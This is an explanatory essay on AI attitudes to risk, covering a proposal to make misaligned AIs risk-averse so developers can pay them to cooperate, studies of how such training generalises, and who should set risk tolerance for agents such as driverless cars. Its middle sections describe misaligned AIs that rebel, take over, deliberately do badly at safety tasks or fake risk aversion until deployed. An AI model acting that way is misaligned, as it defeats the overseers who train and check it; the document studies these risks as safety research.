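A trained agent can end up with a different attitude to risk from the one its designer intended, even if the designer asked people the right questions and carefully turned their answers into a reward function. Training shapes behaviour only in the situations that come up during training, and several attitudes to risk can produce the same behaviour in those situations.

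An agent may not learn the risk attitude its reward implies if a harm is rare in training. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 point per run but has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harm that loses 20,000 points. The shortcut loses 1 point per run on average, so an agent that maximised its reward perfectly would avoid it. But there is about a 90% chance that the harm never happens in 1,000 training runs that take the shortcut, and until it does, training pushes the agent towards the shortcut.

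Training can also miss its target on common events. For example, He and colleagues' language model answered less accurately than the stated threshold required. And an agent that shows the intended attitude on every gamble in training may not show it when the stakes are much higher. That possibility matters most for a recent proposal to use risk aversion as protection against AI systems that turn out to have the wrong goals.

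### Paying a misaligned AI to cooperate

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, starts with a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend. Suppose the AI wants to make paperclips and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Its developers could pay it to cooperate and let it spend the money on paperclips, but if it is risk-neutral, they would have to offer it more than half the universe.

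Thornley and MacAskill therefore suggest training AIs so that each extra unit of resources, such as money or computing power, matters less to them than the last. They recommend *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA), which is the exponential utility described earlier, applied to gains instead of harms:

$$u(x) = 1 - e^{-ax}$$

Here x is the AI's wealth in dollars and a sets how risk-averse it is. In the main example, a is 0.01. A certain $40 then has a utility of 0.33, and a 50% chance of $100 has a utility of 0.32, so the AI takes the $40. It would choose the gamble over a certain $37, because the gamble is worth about $38 to it.

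Under CARA, an AI's choices between gambles don't depend on how much it already owns. It therefore doesn't take bigger risks as it gets richer, and its trainers can work out the right choice without knowing its wealth.

The utility can never exceed 1, so a 50% chance of the universe is worth at most 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks that people are only 51% likely to keep their promise to pay. It still prefers to cooperate if

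$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5$$

which is true when the payment is at least about $394. If the AI discounts future money by 10% a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI would want 98% of the universe for the same deal.

The value of *a* doesn't have to be exact. If it were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would rise to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which might still be affordable for a very capable AI. But if *a* were above about 0.07, the AI would be so risk-averse that it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394.

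The deal fails if the AI is more confident of winning a rebellion than of getting paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful AIs might be that confident. They hope people could first pay less powerful AIs to reveal their real goals and help with safety research.

### Why a risk-averse AI could still be useful

An AI can be cautious with its own money without being cautious with other people's. Thornley and MacAskill compare such an AI to a hedge fund trader, who may dislike personal risk but takes risks with the fund's money because the bonus scheme rewards doing so. An aligned AI could likewise follow instructions to take sensible risks for its user.

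Payment might even get more work out of a misaligned AI, which could otherwise do badly on purpose at tasks that make a takeover harder. If doing a task properly would cut the AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would want to be paid almost 2% of the universe to do it, while the AI in the example would want $1.99.

Risk aversion doesn't combine well with some goals. An AI that cared only about human welfare, and was equally risk-averse about that, might refuse an instruction that slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe, even if following it would almost certainly do great good. The proposal therefore combines risk aversion with following instructions and respecting rules, not with maximising welfare.

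### Objections to the proposal

Payment works best when people can judge the work. If reviewers can't tell sound safety research from research that would help the AI take over, the AI gets paid for either. Thornley and MacAskill suggest auditing some of the work in depth, having another AI criticise it, or delaying payment until people can evaluate it. A five-year delay raises the $394 to $633. For delayed payment to work, the AI must also think it is more likely to be paid for good work than to get away with bad work, whether by rebelling or by fooling the reviewers. If bad work has a 60% chance of passing, a 51% chance of a later reward isn't enough, however large the reward is.

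An AI could also fake risk aversion. If it already wants vast resources and understands that it is in training, it can choose the small, safe prizes until its developers deploy it. Thornley and MacAskill concede that training probably wouldn't fix such an AI. They argue that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it is capable of this kind of deception, and cite an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from 32 examples. The experiment shows how quickly a model can learn to make these choices, but not whether a deceptive model that made them would really be risk-averse.

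If $394 can buy an AI's cooperation, criminals might try to buy it too. The reply is that the AI would trust its developers more, partly because any outside offer might be a test. Outsiders couldn't make up for this by offering more, because the AI would prefer a 51% chance of getting $394 from its developers to a 50% chance of getting the universe from anyone else.

Threats are harder to counter than bribes. The utility function has a ceiling but no floor, so losing $2,000 has a utility of about −485 million. Even a 1-in-100-million chance of that loss outweighs any possible gain. Anyone who could credibly threaten something the AI cares about would have a lot of power over it. Developers could promise to compensate an AI that reports a threat, but only if they can make up for the harm.

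Finally, a sophisticated AI might reason its way out of an attitude that values $394 almost as much as the universe. Thornley and MacAskill agree that the attitude seems unwise, but point out that it is consistent. It satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so nobody can exploit the AI through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Repetition doesn't undermine it either. For n independent copies of a gamble X,

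$$E\left[e^{-a(X_1 + \dots + X_n)}\right] = \left(E\left[e^{-aX}\right]\right)^n$$

The AI rejects a gamble when the average in brackets is above 1. Raising a number above 1 to a higher power keeps it above 1, so an AI that rejects one such gamble will also reject a package of a hundred. Buchak's formula lacks this protection, because an AI using it loses most of its caution when independent harms average out over many runs. But a neural network can only approximate CARA, and the network could drift away from CARA even if no argument persuaded it to.

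### From $100 to astronomical stakes

The proposal works only if risk aversion carries over from small gambles to enormous ones, because developers can't safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world. An agent could make the right choice on every gamble with prizes up to $100 and still gamble on taking over the universe. This would happen if it judged each prize separately and its utility followed the CARA curve up to $100, then continued in a straight line.

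In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on imaginary gambles with prizes up to $100, then offered it prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The test questions included a "Cooperate" option with a higher chance of a moderate payment and a "Rebel" option with a lower chance of a far larger one.

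| Training method | What the model learned from | Chose "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,000 worked answers | 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but with tied options in 300 questions | 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 600 pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | No retraining; an adjustment to the model's internal signals as it runs | 39% |

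Training on such small gambles produced a large change, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. But even the best versions failed to cooperate about 30% of the time. If each choice were independent, a model offered ten chances to rebel would turn them all down only 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

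The models also made mistakes when the choice was not close. With a = 0.01, any gain above $1,000 has a utility of almost exactly 1, so when no option can lose money, the right choice is the option more likely to pay out. The models did not follow even this simple rule reliably. A separately trained reward model scored risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of comparisons, which suggests that recognising the right attitude is much easier than acting on it.

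No method was clearly best across studies. DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning here, but *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* found it consistently better at moving models towards a chosen risk attitude.

### Teaching an attitude as part of a character

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) repeated Zhang and colleagues' training on newer Qwen and Gemma models. Part of what some models learned was the format of the questions. When asked to divide up a budget instead of choosing from a list of options, models trained on lists often answered in their usual template and put the whole budget on the gamble.

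As an alternative, Dhoot and colleagues tested describing a risk-averse character in the first person. One copy of the model saw this description, and a second copy learned to respond like the first without seeing the description. The training situations were open-ended and did not include the numerical two-option menus used in the tests.

On the two Qwen models, character training worked much better than training on lists when the format changed. In four new formats, including one where the model had to act through a software tool, the best character-trained versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the models trained on lists. The character-training figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of 12 versions. On the two Gemma models, training on lists worked as well or better.

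Statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than rules for particular situations. But the largest Gemma model became too cautious, and turned down favourable gambles in every question close to the intended indifference point. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly. That side effect could weaken the case for paying AIs later for work that is hard to evaluate, since an impatient AI would need a larger payment to accept the delay.

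### The attitudes that models already have

Most developers don't train for a particular attitude to risk, but their models have one anyway. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, and prompts didn't remove the added caution.

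Newer models seem to be moving the other way. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing, and looked for the guaranteed amount that each model treated as equally good. It was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as risk-neutral. They attribute the change to newer models increasingly calculating the average payoffs and choosing the option with the larger one. Older models also came closer to neutral when they could reason before answering.

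This may explain why *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that all 12 models it tested were risk-averse. The models had to choose between investments by answering with a single token, which left no room to calculate. The subject may matter too, because a pension investment was the one realistic scenario in which Mikaelson and colleagues found strong risk aversion in GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Buchanan and Foster also found that a model's preferences could shift when they moved an option within the list or added an obviously worse one.

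A model that is risk-neutral over a few tokens may not be risk-neutral over millions of dollars. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models gambles that were equally likely to pay half or one and a half times their average value. The table shows roughly how much of that average each model would give up to receive a guaranteed amount instead. The last row shows the calculated figure for the CARA agent in Thornley and MacAskill's example.

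| Agent | Average payoff of $10 | Average payoff of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B | Under 4% | Under 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| CARA with a = 0.01 | 1% | 50% |

The leading models become more cautious as the stakes rise, but far less than the proposal requires. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up the $10 million gamble only for a guaranteed payment of about $7.6 million, while the CARA agent would accept $5,000,070.

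Some models also take fewer risks on a person's behalf. Kimi K3 valued the 20-token coin flip at 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.8 when choosing for a human, while GPT-5.6 valued it the same in both cases. A company that tested Kimi K3 only on choices for itself would underestimate how cautious it is with customers' money.

### Do stated and acted attitudes agree?

In Dhoot and colleagues' experiments, the models' self-descriptions mostly matched their choices. After character training, the three models where it worked best agreed more with risk-averse statements and less with risk-seeking ones.

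For models without such training, answers about abstract gambles can be a poor guide to realistic decisions. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 was only mildly cautious when gambling with tokens but strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In one scenario, it could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of making 80 or 10. It chose the certain 14 and explained that it didn't value independence for its own sake. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were offered a certain 34 instead, but they calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and took it.

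Opus 5's choice may not be risk aversion, because a model that has no preference for more autonomy has no reason to gamble for it. Its explanation can't settle this, since the reasons models give for their choices are often not the real ones. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict whether a model working as an agent will cheat on a task or break its safety rules. All of their gambles had even odds, so we can learn little from them about how a model would treat a one-in-a-million chance of disaster.

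## Who sets the risk tolerance and how others can check it

Even if training reliably gave an agent the intended risk tolerance, someone would still have to decide whose tolerance to use. Suppose a driverless taxi is behind a cyclist on a narrow road. Passing would save the passenger two minutes, worth 73 cents at the federal value of travel time, but a collision would seriously injure the cyclist. The developer, the insurer and the regulator also have a stake. The amounts below are illustrative, except for the official prices in the regulator's row and the value of the passenger's time.

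| Who | Gain from passing | Loss in a collision | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | $0.73 of time | $730 of delay and distress | 1 in 1,000 |
| Developer | $0.10 of extra income | $100,000 of lost business | 1 in 1 million |
| Regulator | $0.73 of time | $1.44 million for a serious injury | 1 in 2 million |
| Insurer | $0.20 of premium | $1 million claim | 1 in 5 million |
| Cyclist | Nothing | A serious injury | None |

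The passenger would accept 2,000 times as much risk as the regulator, because someone else would suffer most of the harm. The insurer would accept twice as much risk if it doubled its premium.

The cyclist has no reason to accept any risk from this manoeuvre, but if every cyclist had a veto, cars could never pass. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's condition that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The cyclist might agree to share the road with these taxis if, for example, the taxis made cycling safer overall.

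### Should an agent copy its user?

Clatterbuck and colleagues wrote their report for the research group Rethink Priorities, with funding from OpenAI. It focuses mainly on risk attitude, particularly how much more someone cares about the worst outcomes than the best. In their example, two people like a popular restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and each has a 50% chance of getting a table at the popular one. One takes the chance and the other books the mediocre restaurant. An AI assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds couldn't choose correctly for both.

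The report compares two kinds of agent. A *proxy agent* copies its user's risk attitude. With an *off-the-shelf tool*, the developer sets or tightly limits the risk attitude, and users may be able to choose from a menu. Options in between include copying the user within limits or starting from a default that the user can partly adjust.

The choice depends partly on why risk attitudes matter to people. Suppose a financial adviser secretly makes a very risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings, and it pays off. If the client's caution was only a way of getting money, they have lost nothing. If they also care about not having such risks taken with their savings, the adviser has wronged them despite the profit. The second view favours proxy agents, as does an assistant's role as a representative, for example when it writes emails in its user's name.

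A risk-neutral default would suit few people. In the Holt and Laury experiments described in the report, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse and only 13% to 29% were risk-neutral. But copying people's caution on every decision can work against their long-term aims. In an illustration from the broker Charles Schwab, reproduced in the report, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio, with a largest loss of 14%, and to $892,028 in an aggressive one, with a largest loss of 44.4%. An investor can weigh those figures without answering questions about lotteries.

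Clatterbuck and colleagues also doubt that developers can measure individual attitudes well enough to copy them. They think it is a mistake to fit a model to hypothetical lottery choices, because people's choices vary too much with the stakes, the probabilities and the context. They put more trust in people's actual behaviour and general descriptions of themselves. This is a serious objection to using standard gambles to build a proxy for one person, but it matters less when a company sets one weight for a whole fleet of agents, because analysts can cross-check many answers and outsiders can challenge the result.

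### What developers owe users and bystanders

Developers have a duty of care, which means taking reasonable precautions against harm they could foresee. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between breaching it recklessly and breaching it negligently. Someone who drives knowing their brakes are bad is reckless, while someone who never has the brakes checked is negligent. By analogy, a company that never calculated how much risk its reward function allows could be negligent. A company that found its reward function allowed one crash in six, and released the car without other safeguards, would be reckless.

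The report recommends that developers test agents with different risk attitudes and publish each agent's record. For a travel assistant, the record could include the percentage of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. Users who choose from a menu that shows this information take on some of the responsibility. The developer still has to decide what to put on the menu, and probably shouldn't offer an investment assistant that puts everything into lottery tickets. The report gives no general threshold for recklessness, because what counts as reckless depends on the stakes and the setting.

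When developers don't know a user's attitude to risk, Buchak says they should assume the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver needs every passenger's permission to drive with broken seatbelts, but doesn't need permission to fix them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this treats causing a loss as worse than denying someone a gain, which is already a risk-averse judgement. Their objection is stronger for investments than for seatbelts, where a passenger could die.

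Neither kind of agent automatically protects other people. If a passenger is very risk-averse about being late, a car that copies that risk aversion might drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit and endanger others.

### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla already offers drivers a menu of this kind. Its driver-assistance system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a person must supervise it. The owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists five speed profiles. Sloth, the default, stays under the speed limit. Chill keeps to slower lanes, Standard matches the flow of traffic, Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max drives faster still.

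The named profiles replaced a more precise control. An earlier version of Tesla's manual describes a setting for the maximum percentage over the detected speed limit. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the scroll wheel on the steering wheel now selects a profile instead of an exact speed offset, and more assertive profiles have higher top speeds. Drivers can understand "10% over the limit" on its own, but to understand "Hurry" they need to know how Tesla defines it.

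In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla about its Mad Max speed profile after drivers reported that it could exceed speed limits. The agency said that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" (Shepardson, 2025). It had also opened an investigation that month covering 2.9 million Teslas (Claims Journal, 2025). The formal request for information that followed (NHTSA, 2025) covers red lights, wrong-way driving, lane use and railway crossings, but doesn't mention speeding. In it, the agency asks for the software version in each incident but not the speed profile, although the vehicle logs it requests might show the profile.

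European regulators approve such driving systems before they go on sale, while American companies certify their own. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved a European version in April 2026 after more than a year and a half of testing, and warns that it isn't comparable with the American version. Traficom (2026), the Finnish regulator, reported in June that drivers could set the European version to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%, but not to go above 120 kilometres per hour on motorways. Where the limit is 80, this setting allows 120, and a car has 2.25 times as much energy in a crash at 120 as at 80.

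Tesla says it offers the offset because the system sometimes misreads speed limits and because a car obeying the limit can disrupt faster traffic. Traficom accepts that any car can speed, but points out that the setting also enables deliberate speeding, which is already very common in Finland. EU member states were due to vote on wider approval in October 2026. The menu also varies by country. When The Driven tested the system in Australia in June 2026, the menu listed four profiles and did not include Mad Max.

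By Clatterbuck and colleagues' standard, the manual's main omission is a safety record for each profile. Drivers can't make an informed choice about risk because the manual describes how the car will behave but not how often it will crash. Pedestrians and other drivers have no say in which profile is used.

Making the driver responsible doesn't fully solve this. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, even though Uber had disabled an automatic braking system and the car alerted the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. A Tesla driver has more control, since they choose the profile and can take over at any time, but Tesla decides how fast each profile goes. In a car without a driver, there is nobody but the company to hold responsible. NHTSA (2026) began reviewing a petition in October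 that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones.

### Why an average isn't neutral

A company might try to be fair by averaging everyone's views. Suppose it does this for the warehouse robot. The idle policy earns no points and does no harm, the careful policy earns 6 points with a 1% chance of harm, and the fast policy earns 10 points with a 5% chance of harm. The company won't mix policies at random. It asks three people for a penalty per harm and a harm limit, and each person sets the limit at the chance of harm under their preferred policy.

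| Person | Penalty per harm | Preferred policy | Harm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 50 | Fast | 5% |
| Customer | 80 | Fast | 5% |
| Worker beside the robot | 2,000 | Idle | 0% |

Three reasonable-sounding methods give three different answers:

| Method | Result | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Average the penalties | 710 points per harm | Idle |
| Average the limits | 3.3% | Careful |
| Vote | Two to one | Fast |

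Even "average the penalties" is ambiguous, because the company could express the same three opinions as the number of harms each person would accept per point. Those numbers are 1/50, 1/80 and 1/2,000. Their average is 0.011, which is equivalent to a penalty of about 91. With that penalty, the robot would choose the fast policy instead of staying idle.

Each method favours different people. Averaging the penalties gives the most influence to whoever names the largest number, so it rewards exaggeration. Voting ignores how strongly people feel, and here it lets two people who face no danger outvote the one who does. Buchak's rule would use the worker's penalty of 2,000, but only if somebody decides that 2,000 is reasonable.

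The best-known result on combining such preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences among lotteries obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group's do too. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from a constant that affects no choice:

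$$U = a_1u_1 + a_2u_2 + \dots + a_nu_n$$

The theorem doesn't determine the weights $a_i$, which set how much each person counts. Equal weights aren't an obvious choice, because utilities have no common unit. If the company adds the three people's scores in points, idle has the highest total at 0, compared with −3.3 for careful and −76.5 for fast. If it first rescales each person's scores to run from 0 for their worst policy to 1 for their best, careful has the highest total at 2.44, compared with 2 for fast and 1 for idle.

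Both calculations are consistent with the theorem. Rescaling prevents one person's large numbers from determining the whole result, but it also reduces the worker's fear of injury to the same weight as the customer's wish for faster service. Someone has to decide whether that is fair, because the theorem doesn't settle it.

### The "careful and competent" driver

Governments can settle some of these disagreements by setting a public standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, as CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* explains. The Act requires the government to write safety principles aimed at ensuring that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that they make British roads safer overall.

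In June 2026, the government published ten draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary documents, reports that the full legal framework should be ready by late 2027.

The draft sets the safety bar at the level of careful and competent drivers, the minimum the Act allows. The department considers this stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this bar too low for a machine. Others feared that a higher one would delay cars that could save lives.

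The draft principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. They set no target number of collisions because, the department argues, British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, collision data are unreliable in some areas, and the results would arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The arithmetic supports the first point. To show with 95% confidence that a harm happens less than once per 100 million kilometres, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without that harm happening.

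A reward designer could still derive several requirements from the draft:

- Cars should obey traffic laws, so the designer shouldn't let saved minutes pay for speeding. An offset like the one in Finland would conflict with this principle, but the principles don't cover systems that a driver must supervise.
- Cars should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users. The designer could set separate harm limits for cyclists, pedestrians and passengers.
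- Comparisons with people should use sober, attentive, law-abiding drivers in similar places. The average driver's crash rate there can only be an upper bound on the harm limit.

The draft doesn't say how far below that bound the limit should be. It asks cars to minimise potential harm without saying how to weigh a passenger's broken arm against a higher chance of killing a pedestrian, or whether one crash that kills ten people is worse than ten that kill one each. Two cars could also pass the same behavioural tests even if their reward functions set very different risk tolerances.

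Insurers would probably welcome more precision. Nine of the 65 organisations that answered the call for evidence were insurers, and according to the Department for Transport's summary, many respondents saw the principles as a way to define acceptable risk for insurance. But the department left explainability to other parts of the regulations, so the draft principles don't require a company to disclose the trade-offs in its reward function.

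### Records that others can inspect

In 2022, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Nathan Lambert and colleagues proposed a format for such disclosures called *Reward Reports*. A Reward Report records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective, whom it affects and how they evaluate it. The designers update the report as the system changes and log each revision, because a system that keeps learning can stop matching their original description.

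A company could add a one-page table that translates its weights into consequences. Here is an invented one for the delivery vehicle discussed earlier, after the respondent settled on 200 damage events per injury:

| Commitment | Current value | Approved by | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted risk of injury to avoid a 30-minute delay | 1 in 1 million | Safety board | March 2026, from 1 in 500,000 |
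| Accepted risk of property damage to avoid the same delay | 1 in 5,000 | Operations director | June 2026, from 1 in 2,000 |
| Damage events as bad as one injury | 200 | Safety board | June 2026, from 250 |
| Harm limit per 10 million deliveries | 5 injuries | Chief executive | Never |
| Attitude to large accidents | One crash injuring ten is as bad as ten injuring one each | Safety board | Never |

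An outsider can check this table for consistency by dividing 1 million by 5,000, which gives 200, as it should. But the log contains an error, because the two accepted risks before June implied 500 damage events per injury, not 250. An inspector who noticed this could ask which number the vehicles had used. A stated limit also makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standard, which a change to a weight does not.

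The table needs to include its assumptions, because in the left-turn example a longer time limit alone more than doubled the accepted risk. The table should also show how many injuries the vehicles have actually caused, because a trained agent may not follow its reward function. Companies may be reluctant to publish any of this, since a written price for an injury could look terrible in court. Showing the table confidentially to regulators and insurers would reduce that problem, but bystanders would then have to trust them.

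### Can non-experts read a reward function?

Publishing the raw weights would be enough to let ordinary people check an agent's risk tolerance if they could see what the weights imply. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested whether people without AI expertise can write and interpret reward functions. The tasks involved moving a suitcase with a robot, stacking blocks, and collecting a passenger in a battery-powered car.

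In the main study, 15 people watched videos of a behaviour and tried to specify it in two ways. To set a *goal*, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. To set *rewards*, they filled in a table of scores for taking each action when each fact was true. Another 15 people saw a finished goal or reward table and picked which of three videos matched it. Of the 30 participants, 21 had never taken an AI course.

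| Test | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Write a specification | 18% | 47% |
| Write one after clearer videos (5 new people) | 73% | 67% |
| Write one with simpler scoring (15 new people) | 67% | 67% |
| Predict the behaviour | 93% | 91% |

Goals scored low in the first test mostly because people listed temporary steps, such as the robot holding the suitcase, as part of the final result. Rewards had no advantage once the videos were clearer. Rani and colleagues conclude that people are about as good with rewards as with goals but strongly prefer goals. People also took longer to write rewards, averaging 149 seconds compared with 82 for goals.

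These results are encouraging but preliminary, because the samples were small and the tasks simple. Picking one of three videos is much easier than working out what an agent will do in a new situation. Most importantly for risk tolerance, nothing in the tasks happened by chance, so the participants never had to work out an accepted risk from a set of rewards. A table of accepted risks would give them that figure directly.
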